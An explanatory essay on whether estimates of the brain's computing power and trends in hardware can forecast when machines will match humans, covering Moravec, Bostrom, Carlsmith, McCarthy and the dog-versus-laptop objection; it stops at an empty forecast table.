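# Computing power and intelligence in arguments about when machines will surpass humans

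## The two arguments and the terms they use

The hardware argument is a way of forecasting when machines will become as intelligent as humans. Its proponents estimate how many basic operations a human brain performs per second, then use the falling price of computers to predict the year when a cheap machine will perform as many. They expect human-level machines soon after that year. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version in the 1990s and put the year in the 2020s. Critics reply that a laptop may already match a dog's brain in operations per second but still cannot do what a dog does.

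A laptop calculates faster than any animal. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, the rare people with a gift for mental arithmetic are only about 100 times as fast as the average person, while computers are millions or billions of times faster. A dog can cross a cluttered room it has never seen, catch a ball, recognize its owner by smell and learn which visitors carry food. Nobody has produced a program that lets a laptop do all of this as well as a dog, even with a camera and legs attached.

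We can't tell from the picture alone whether the laptop lacks computing power or a program. Speed at arithmetic is a poor guide to computing power, because a brain can do a great deal of computing and still be bad at sums. Moravec points out that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes the arithmetic that a few hundred, wired for the purpose, could do in milliseconds.

### Terms

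Computing power here means the number of basic operations a machine can carry out per second, whatever program it runs. The usual unit today is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication) per second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so his figure of 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. The two units do not convert exactly, but the estimates in this debate are too rough for the difference to matter much.

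Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce an AI model, while the computing power needed to run the model afterwards is a rate, measured in operations per second. A machine that does 10^14 operations per second does about 3 × 10^21 in a year, and a machine a hundred times slower needs a century to reach the same total. Moravec imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, doing the learning once and passing the result to many modest machines, so that a cheap computer might run a program it could never have produced.

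A program is the method a machine follows, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it from data. A trained neural network is a program in this sense.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Task performance is a narrower term for how well a system does on one specified task or test. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones the system was not prepared for. Chess shows the difference between the two. McCarthy noted that programs reached grandmaster level with only a few of the intellectual mechanisms a human player uses, "substituting large amounts of computation for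 understanding".

Human-level AI, again following McCarthy, means programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. Superintelligence is a much higher standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. "Smarter than humans" can mean anything between the two, and its meaning also depends on which humans are being compared. The roboticist Alan Winfield, arguing in 2014 against the forecast that robots would be smarter than humans by 2029, asked whether the forecasters meant a newborn, a two-year-old or a well-educated adult.

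### The hardware argument

With its steps laid out, the argument looks like this:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about X operations per second.
2. A machine cheap enough for ordinary use will do X operations per second by year Y.
3. Programs that turn this computing power into human-level ability will follow soon after the hardware.
4. So machines will match humans soon after Y, and surpass them soon after that.

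In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, a figure he extrapolated from the retina. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s, and by "cheap" he meant about $1,000 for a machine "brain". He thought the price mattered because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when real people cost so much less.

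The step from matching humans to surpassing them also requires ability to keep rising as computing power passes the brain's. Neither the estimate of X nor the price trend guarantees this.

An estimate of the brain's computing power can be badly wrong and still give a usable date for the hardware, so long as the trend in computing power lasts. Bostrom's range for the brain runs from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, a factor of a thousand. Computing power that doubles every 12 to 18 months grows by that factor in ten to fifteen years. Bostrom noted that raising his upper estimate tenfold would delay the date by only three to five years.

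There is no comparable trend for software, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. The argument's supporters have acknowledged this. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom concluded that human-level computing power would almost certainly arrive well before 2050, but granted that it is harder to analyse rigorously how long the software will take. A 1998 review of Moravec's book in the magazine Lingua Franca called software the "more formidable obstacle".

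Moravec's main evidence that programs improve as hardware does was the record of computer vision. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, complex grey patches at 10, and a road at 100. He also observed that learning took over from hand-coding as machines grew more powerful, so programmers needed to understand less of what they were building. He supported this with an argument from evolution, which produced intelligence without any understanding, in what he estimated were at most about 10^18 survival experiments. He argued that engineers with enough computing power could do the same through a feasible amount of trial and error. Bostrom relied more on neuroscience. He argued that once researchers knew the brain's few learning rules and enough of its initial structure, they could build a network that learned from its surroundings as a child does.

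In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the link between computing power and intelligence. He observed that chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved with faster machines, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they demanded so much computing. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, progress in chess tells us little about their problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous computing power as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge at the same pace. Moravec replied that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers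 received vastly bigger machines overnight.

I think this is a real retreat, but a reasonable one. Computing power may well have been the bottleneck in 1998 but could stop being one before year Y, and then the date for the hardware would no longer be the date for the program.

### The animal objection

The critics' argument also has a conclusion about dates, but it reaches a more modest conclusion on the way:

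1. On the measure used for the human brain, a laptop has at least as much computing power as a dog's brain.
2. No available program makes a laptop, or a robot under its control, as capable as a dog.
3. So computing power is not intelligence. (The weak conclusion.)
4. Machines must reach the level of a dog before they reach the level of a human, and the way from dog to human is long.
5. So human-level machines are far off. (The strong conclusion.)

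Whether the opening premise holds depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. A dog's brain has very roughly a twentieth of the volume of a human one, so scaling down Moravec's figure gives about 5 million MIPS, or 5 × 10^12 operations per second. The graphics chip in a good laptop can do that, but it falls short of Bostrom's upper estimate, scaled down the same way, by a factor of about a thousand. The critic therefore has to use the low figure, which also yields the early dates. This is reasonable in an argument against people who accept that figure.

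If we accept that figure, the dog alone is enough to establish the weak conclusion, because it has the computing power but lacks the ability. Winfield reached the same conclusion by analogy. He wrote that building a robot as intelligent as a human takes a lot of computing power, much as building a cathedral takes a lot of marble, but that without a design and the know-how to carry it out there will be no cathedral.

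Moravec and Bostrom would both accept the weak conclusion, because their argument has a separate premise for programs. It refutes only someone who thinks that fast hardware becomes intelligent by itself. I think the comparison is most useful as a test of the word "soon". If programs follow hardware within a few years, dog-like programs should appear within a few years of dog-level laptops, and each further year without them is evidence against the premise. The test is imperfect, since a missing program may only mean that few people have tried to build an artificial dog.

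The strong conclusion assumes that machines must reach dog level before human level. This treats intelligence as a ladder with the dog on a lower rung, which is a much bigger assumption than any the weak conclusion needs. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computers flood this landscape like rising water, so the skills we share with dogs go under last. McCarthy, who disagreed with Moravec about hardware, also rejected the ladder. He held that programs may have abilities that children acquire only as teenagers and lack others that two-year-olds have. Even Winfield's first objection to the 2029 date was that intelligence is not one thing that humans or animals have more or less of. If he is right, we cannot judge how far a machine is from matching a human at,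 say, mathematics just from its failure to match a dog.

Writers who compare machines with animals do not always say which conclusion they are arguing for. Greg Fish's essay about his dog, *why my dog is smarter than your a.i.* (Weird Things), is mostly about personality and preferences, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used cats and dogs to argue that current AI systems lack something basic.

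### McCarthy and Moravec

The disagreement over computing power and programs is as old as the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

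Moravec came to doubt this as McCarthy's student in the early 1970s. He was working on stereoscopic vision with a PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at a little under 1 MIPS, and he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that it quickly became obvious the machine was far too slow to do even that job in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he finished on 12 May 1976, he argued that existing computers were about a million times too weak and that the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade. He drew an analogy with flight, writing that "With enough power anything will fly." Early aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, and designers refined the aerodynamics after they had flown some bad aeroplanes. He accused influential colleagues of snobbery for wanting to find the laws of intelligence first,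 which he compared to waiting for universal laws of rocket construction before building rockets.

McCarthy replied briefly in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file dated 29 May. He argued that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for, but that present computers could reach it if "well enough programmed". He conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

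Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only the machines were lacking. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures on vision to argue against it. By those figures, the PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, less than two days, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times the PDP-10 figure in computer time, so if the brute-force program existed, he could show it working, slowly, on a single picture.

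This seems to me a good reply to the claim about known solutions, but a weaker one to the rest of the essay. A researcher who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas, and Moravec's case was largely that more computing power would let people try more of them. The two men's central claims are compatible. McCarthy claimed that a program for human-level intelligence exists that would run on a 1976 computer, though nobody can check this until someone finds the program. Moravec's claim was about how people were likely to find such programs.

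McCarthy and Moravec's main disagreement was over forecasting. McCarthy liked to say that success depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which Moravec remembered as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1978 version that lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Such breakthroughs cannot be forecast by extending a trend line. In 2007 McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come.

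The history up to then gave both Moravec and McCarthy some support. Moravec had written in 1976 that computers were improving tenfold every five years while the results in AI stayed "embarrassingly sparse", which seems to support McCarthy. He later argued that AI researchers had seen little of the improvement. Falling prices had led to cheaper machines for more people, while the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. He attributed this mainly to a lack of money, and in small part to McCarthy's having taught generations of students that they needed nothing faster. Moravec's *ripples and puddles* argues that the view that hardware was already sufficient is plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

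Moravec's 1976 essay still persuades people. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a machine-vision researcher at Oxford who had spent months designing networks by hand to include assumptions about images. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more computing power beat the hand-built approach, and the researcher soon traced the lesson back to Moravec. McCarthy could still have replied that somebody had to find the learning method that used all that computing power.

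## How the computing power of a brain is estimated

Brains do not execute instructions, so an estimate of a brain's operations per second is an estimate of how many a computer would need to do the same work. Researchers have mostly made such estimates in two ways. Some take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, work out how many operations per second the computer needs for it, and scale up to the whole brain, as Moravec did from the eye. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells and assign each signal a number of operations, as Bostrom did to get his higher figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined both approaches for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts, and warned that the science is very far from settled.

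### Moravec's retina method

Moravec started with the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and roboticists had already written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina into the brain. Each one signals a difference in light within a small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion).

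A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in a comparable video image. The retina seems to process about ten images per second. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
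- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's size relative to the retina) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the brain.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, its main signalling cells. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell. His estimate of the hardware needed therefore assumes that somebody will find such programs.

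Moravec supported his estimate of the brain's computing power with a comparison to chess. A general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to process chess moves as fast as Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) added that hardly anyone else could. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain had ten times as much computing power, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the comparison rules out very little.

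Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each stores one byte, they hold 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. He attributed the match to people configuring computers to respond on a human timescale. The explanation is reasonable, but one byte per synapse was a guess, and he noted that machines built for other purposes have quite different ratios of memory to speed.

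### Why Moravec's figure moved

Moravec recalled in 2004 how he had arrived at 10^14. In 1974 he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got roughly 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he turned to the retina and found that its edge and motion detection would take 10^9 operations per second. He multiplied this by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he used the ratio of volumes instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the result rose to 10^14. (Carlsmith credits the 10^14 to the 1988 book, which does not fit this account.)

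The estimate for the retina stayed the same between the 1980s and the 1990s, so the tenfold increase in the estimate for the brain came entirely from the choice of ratio. Other ratios were possible. Carlsmith calculated that the brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and between 100,000 and a million times as many synapses, but uses only about 4,000 times as much energy. Starting from 10^9 for the retina, these ratios give estimates from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. The ratio by size is also uncertain, because Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, whereas Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. Using Sarpeshkar's figure would lower the estimate for the brain to about 4 × 10^12.

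Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper in 1998, preferred neuron counts because the retina's tissue has a different structure from the rest of the brain. Moravec replied that evolution can shrink neurons and fit in more of them using the same energy and materials, which would make the number of cells a poor guide to how much computing a piece of tissue does. Neither man could test his preferred ratio, because nobody knew how much computing a second brain region required, to compare with the retina.

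Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Modern neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need far more computing power than the programs of the 1990s. Moravec's method allows 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre, whereas Carlsmith estimated that a network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues uses about 10^7 FLOP/s for each output cell and one by Batty and colleagues about 10^8. Scaling the network estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

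These networks have to predict a cell's firing in detail, which is harder than finding edges. Their designers were also aiming for accuracy and had little reason to minimize computation. Carlsmith treated the results as weak evidence for a high figure, though worth understanding better. The results do show that the 10^9 estimate for the retina depends on what one thinks the retina is for.

### Bostrom's range

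Bostrom reached his upper figure without choosing a part of the brain to imitate. He multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second and thought the true value could not be much higher. It could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together to keep noise from obscuring their signal, and a program could do the pool's computation just once. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the low end of his range. He expected the retina to be, if anything, less redundant than the cortex, the brain's outer layer, because evolution has probably optimised a simple job like finding edges more thoroughly than it has optimised thought.

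Bostrom also saw a difficulty with the low figure. To replace a thousand neurons with one efficient module, engineers have to know what those neurons do. If they have to build a whole brain to learn this, the first human-level AI will need the higher amount of computing power, and the low figure might apply only to later machines.

The least reliable number in the multiplication is the 100 signals per second. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of even 1.8 pulses per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 pulse per second. With that rate and Bostrom's other numbers, the product falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15. The firing rate, which now looks too high, therefore accounts for most of the thousandfold gap between the two ends of Bostrom's range.

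### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right program. He did not try to find the number "equivalent" to a brain, a notion he considered unclear. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to learn from is a steel one. A builder who studied the steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but would not learn the smallest number needed.

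**The mechanistic method** adds up the operations needed to model the signals between cells. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses, and at each synapse it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. In the simplest model, each takes one operation, because the program only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per spike for complications, such as the way the flow of ions into the cell changes after a spike. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

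The program must also work out when each neuron fires. This takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain with the very simple units of artificial neural networks, about 10^15 with Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model of spiking, and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron. For learning, Carlsmith allowed at most 100 operations per spike at a synapse. He doubted that other signals, including those from the brain's non-neuronal cells, would add much, since most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. The parts of the calculation agree so well partly because he started from one operation per spike and added a margin. He said that his low and high ends were "neither principled nor fully independent".

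Carlsmith's largest doubt about neuron firing concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers to do it accurately. Running a network like that for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith found the result suggestive but did not treat it as strong evidence, partly because a more thorough search might turn up a smaller network. He also pointed out that even if predicting a system, such as a hurricane, takes a supercomputer, the system itself can't necessarily do everything a supercomputer can.

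An overestimate is just as possible. Carlsmith tried the mechanistic method on the V100, a data-centre graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is too high by a factor of about 200,000. Counting synapses may lead to a similar overestimate. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, and a program that worked with those variables might need far less computing. But if the modeller leaves out something that matters, the estimate will be too low.

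Moravec used the **functional method**. Carlsmith gave it less weight than the mechanistic method because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Estimates based on the visual cortex avoid some of that problem, but nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Carlsmith took these estimates as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

**The limit method** estimates an upper bound on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this would allow at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. A FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, so the bound in FLOP/s should be lower. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than this kind of bound allows, but he did not consider the argument conclusive.

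**The communication method** estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves around inside it. The research group AI Impacts estimated that rate, then assumed that brains have the same ratio of FLOP/s to communication speed as a sample of computers. This gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith did not vet. The estimate depends entirely on the assumed ratio, and a brain is very different from the computers in the sample.

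Overall, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These estimates assume that the machine has the right program, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. They do not include the compute used in training to produce that program. Even if his best guesses are right, he wrote, we should not infer that AI systems as capable as the brain will appear anytime soon.

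Many older estimates fall in or near the range from 10^13 to 10^17, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of those that Carlsmith lists from 1989 to 2017 multiply synapses by firing rates and differ mainly in the numbers they use, so if that approach is wrong, they all are. His interviews suggest that experts disagree because some want evidence before adding detail to simple models that have had some success, while others want evidence before leaving out any of the cell's complexity. Present knowledge satisfies neither group, so the estimate depends heavily on which one has to prove its case.

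### A dog and a laptop

The same estimates can give a figure for a dog's computing power if we know how its brain compares with a human one. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, measured the brains of eight carnivoran species. They dissolved the tissue to free the cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. The brains of the two dogs they measured had an average weight of 86.5 grams and an average of about 2.25 billion neurons, 528 million of them in the cerebral cortex. These averages exclude the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, so the whole-brain figures are slightly low.

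Moravec used a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres for the human brain. At roughly one gram per cubic centimetre, the dog's brain is about a seventeenth of that size. The gap in neurons is wider, since humans have about 86 billion, or 38 times as many as the dog. Dividing the human estimates by 17 and by 38 gives these figures, in operations per second:

| Estimate | Human brain | Dog, scaled by volume | Dog, scaled by neurons |
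|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 6 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 10^15 | 6 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Bostrom, upper figure; Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 6 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 |

A laptop with a strong graphics chip that performs 10^13 FLOP/s would have two to four times the computing power of a dog's brain on Moravec's estimate. The dog's brain would have three to six times the laptop's computing power if a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and several hundred times if a human brain takes 10^17. A laptop that performs 10^12 FLOP/s would exceed the dog's brain only at the low end of Carlsmith's range. A V100, at 10^14 FLOP/s, would exceed it on every estimate in the table except the highest.

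Carlsmith's 10^15 would probably be enough to match a human brain, and a good program might need much less. A laptop that falls short of a figure in the table could therefore still be powerful enough.

Using neurons instead of volume changes the estimate for the dog only twofold, but this is partly chance. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that a raccoon has nearly as many neurons as a dog, in a brain less than half the weight. A brown bear's brain weighs more than three times as much as a dog's and has about four times as many neurons, but less than half as many in the cortex. Nearly all the bear's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The estimate of the computing power a bear needs is therefore about four times the dog's if we count all neurons, but less than half if we count only those in the cortex.

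Scaling Carlsmith's main calculation by the total number of neurons is a shortcut, because the calculation depends on synapses and some neurons have far fewer than others. The cerebellum holds about 80% of human neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and most of its neurons are small cells with comparatively few synapses. A count of synapses in a dog's brain would be a better basis for comparing it with a human's.

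### Memory, data movement and precision

FLOP/s measures only how fast a machine can do arithmetic. If the machine cannot store the numbers it needs or fetch them in time, its processors sit idle. Carlsmith believed that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling, but he set the problem aside by assuming that a machine has enough of everything else, which may not be true of a real laptop.

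On Moravec's assumptions, a laptop can be ahead of a dog's brain in speed but far behind in memory. At his figure of one byte per synapse, a human brain holds 100 terabytes. Scaling this down in the same way as the speed estimates gives a dog's brain between 2.6 and 5.8 terabytes. A laptop with 64 gigabytes of working memory can hold one or two percent of that. Even at one bit per synapse, a dog's brain would hold at least five times as much as the laptop.

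Bostrom thought that speed would be the harder requirement to meet because, at his figure of 100 signals per second, each synapse would need hundreds of operations per second but only about one byte of storage. At 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the same synapse needs only 0.5 to 5 operations per second, so the byte of storage is no longer small by comparison. He expected that a program that replaced whole groups of neurons could also reduce the memory needed by at least a factor of ten. If the brain of Moravec's dog needs 2.6 terabytes or more at one byte per synapse, a tenfold saving would still leave at least 260 gigabytes, which is too much for the laptop's 64 gigabytes.

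Keeping the rest of the data on the laptop's drive would be too slow. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second takes almost nine minutes to read 2.6 terabytes once, while the average synapse in a dog's brain, at Carlsmith's firing rates, receives a spike every one to ten seconds. The brain avoids this delay because it stores its long-term memory where it computes, whereas an ordinary computer has to move data between memory and processor.

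Ordinary chips also do unnecessary arithmetic that the mechanistic method leaves out. Carlsmith counted operations for a synapse only when a spike arrived, but current neural networks often multiply by zero when there is no signal. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times per second would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a human brain. Scaling by neuron count gives at least 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a dog, which is at least 260 times what the laptop can do. Some newer chips skip the zeros, so this is an engineering problem rather than a limit on what computers can do.

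Numerical precision can raise the laptop's ranking. A standard floating-point number uses 32 bits, but synapses seem to be much less precise. Published estimates of one synapse's storage range from less than one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be enough. Many chips do several times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 32. If our laptop does four times as many, its speed rises from 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 operations per second. On the 10^15 estimate, it then overtakes the dog if we scale by neurons, but not if we scale by volume. The result of a comparison can therefore be ambiguous if the precision of the laptop's operations isn't given.

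A computer's effective power also depends on the kind of work it does. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, but Moravec estimated the machine's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. He estimated that a universal computer may need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for the task. A graphics chip is less specialised than Deep Blue, but it reaches its highest speeds only when it can split the work into many similar operations. Nobody knows whether most of the work of a program with a dog's abilities could be split this way.

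## How hardware trends are turned into a date

Once a forecaster has a figure for the brain, one line of arithmetic turns it into a year:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(power needed / power available)

The power needed is the estimate for the brain, and the power available is what a machine of the chosen price can do today. The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Personal computers performed a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to a passage by Moravec that Bostrom quotes, and Moravec thought a brain needed 100 million MIPS. The ratio is about a million, or about 20 doublings. At 18 months each, they would take 30 years, which gives a date of 2027.

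Moravec found that the doubling time had fallen from 24 months after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. The same 20 doublings end in 2017 if each takes 12 months and in 2037 if each takes 24. His estimate of the 2020s falls between those dates. In the caption to his graph, he was more cautious and wrote only that humanlike robots would be possible before the middle of the century.

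### Why the date looks firm

A badly wrong estimate of the brain's computing power can still give a usable hardware date, because the date depends on the logarithm of the estimate. An error of a factor of ten shifts the date by only 3.3 doubling times.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Years, at 12 months each | Years, at 18 months | Years, at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
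| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion times | 33.2 | 33 | 50 | 66 |

The two ends of Carlsmith's main range differ by a factor of 10,000, but an 18-month doubling time puts their dates only 20 years apart.

The price of the machine affects the date in the same way. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected 10^13 operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The first machine costs 10,000 times as much as the second, a gap that takes about 20 years to close if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

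An error in the doubling time changes the date more, because the logarithm does not shrink it. If the doubling time is twice as long as the forecaster thinks, the wait is twice as long too. Forecasters therefore had to argue that the trend would last. Moravec recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had predicted that progress would end when the details on chips approached 3 micrometres, but that the industry then sped up, using solutions that had been in research laboratories for years. Bostrom trusted the trend only until about 2012. He also preferred to measure computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because manufacturers might keep selling more power for the money after individual chips stopped getting faster.

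The formula has no term for the program. To get a date for intelligence, a forecaster has to add the delay between the arrival of the hardware and the arrival of a program that makes good use of it. The logarithm in the formula doesn't reduce errors in this delay, so if researchers need 40 years longer than expected to find the program, the forecast is off by 40 years. The delay could also be negative, since a good enough program might need much less power than a brain. Two forecasters who agree on the hardware date to within five years may still have no idea how long the delay will be.

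### The forecasts and their record

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady progress of hardware. But he thought writing the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so he expected machines to become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

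Vinge also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would close even that gap in 50 years. Vinge did not expect the trend to last that long. He thought hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate chip design, and then there might never be a superhuman machine.

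Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, wrote in Partisan Review (2000) that a $1,000 computer had computing power somewhere between that of an insect and a mouse. He expected it to equal one human brain in about 2020, a thousand brains by 2030 and ten billion by 2050. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He called this computing power a "necessary-but not sufficient" ingredient of human intelligence.

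Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, depending on the doubling time. The formula gives dates up to about two years earlier than these. AI researchers might have to wait another decade for machines that powerful. He also made what he called "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscience would supply the knowledge needed for the software. His paper set out the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of this century.

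The hardware claims are fairly easy to check. The US Department of Energy ordered an $85 million machine for 2000 that would run at 10^13 operations per second, and by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) wrote that Moravec had "just about nailed" the supercomputer forecast and gave 2008 as the year computers reached 10^13. Bostrom's record puts that several years earlier. Yudkowsky's footnotes also give two different figures for a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips, 10^16 and 10^18. By either figure, ten pods were enough to reach Bostrom's 10^17 by 2021.

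A gaming graphics card is a reasonable test of the trend for cheap machines. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 at $1,599, is specified at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Adjusted for inflation, Moravec's $1,000 would have paid for the card but not the rest of the computer. Performance doubled nearly 20 times in the 25 years between the personal computer of 1997 and this card, or about once every 15 months. The comparison slightly overstates the trend, because a graphics card is more specialised than a general-purpose processor.

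| Forecast | Hardware claim | Result | Intelligence claim | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
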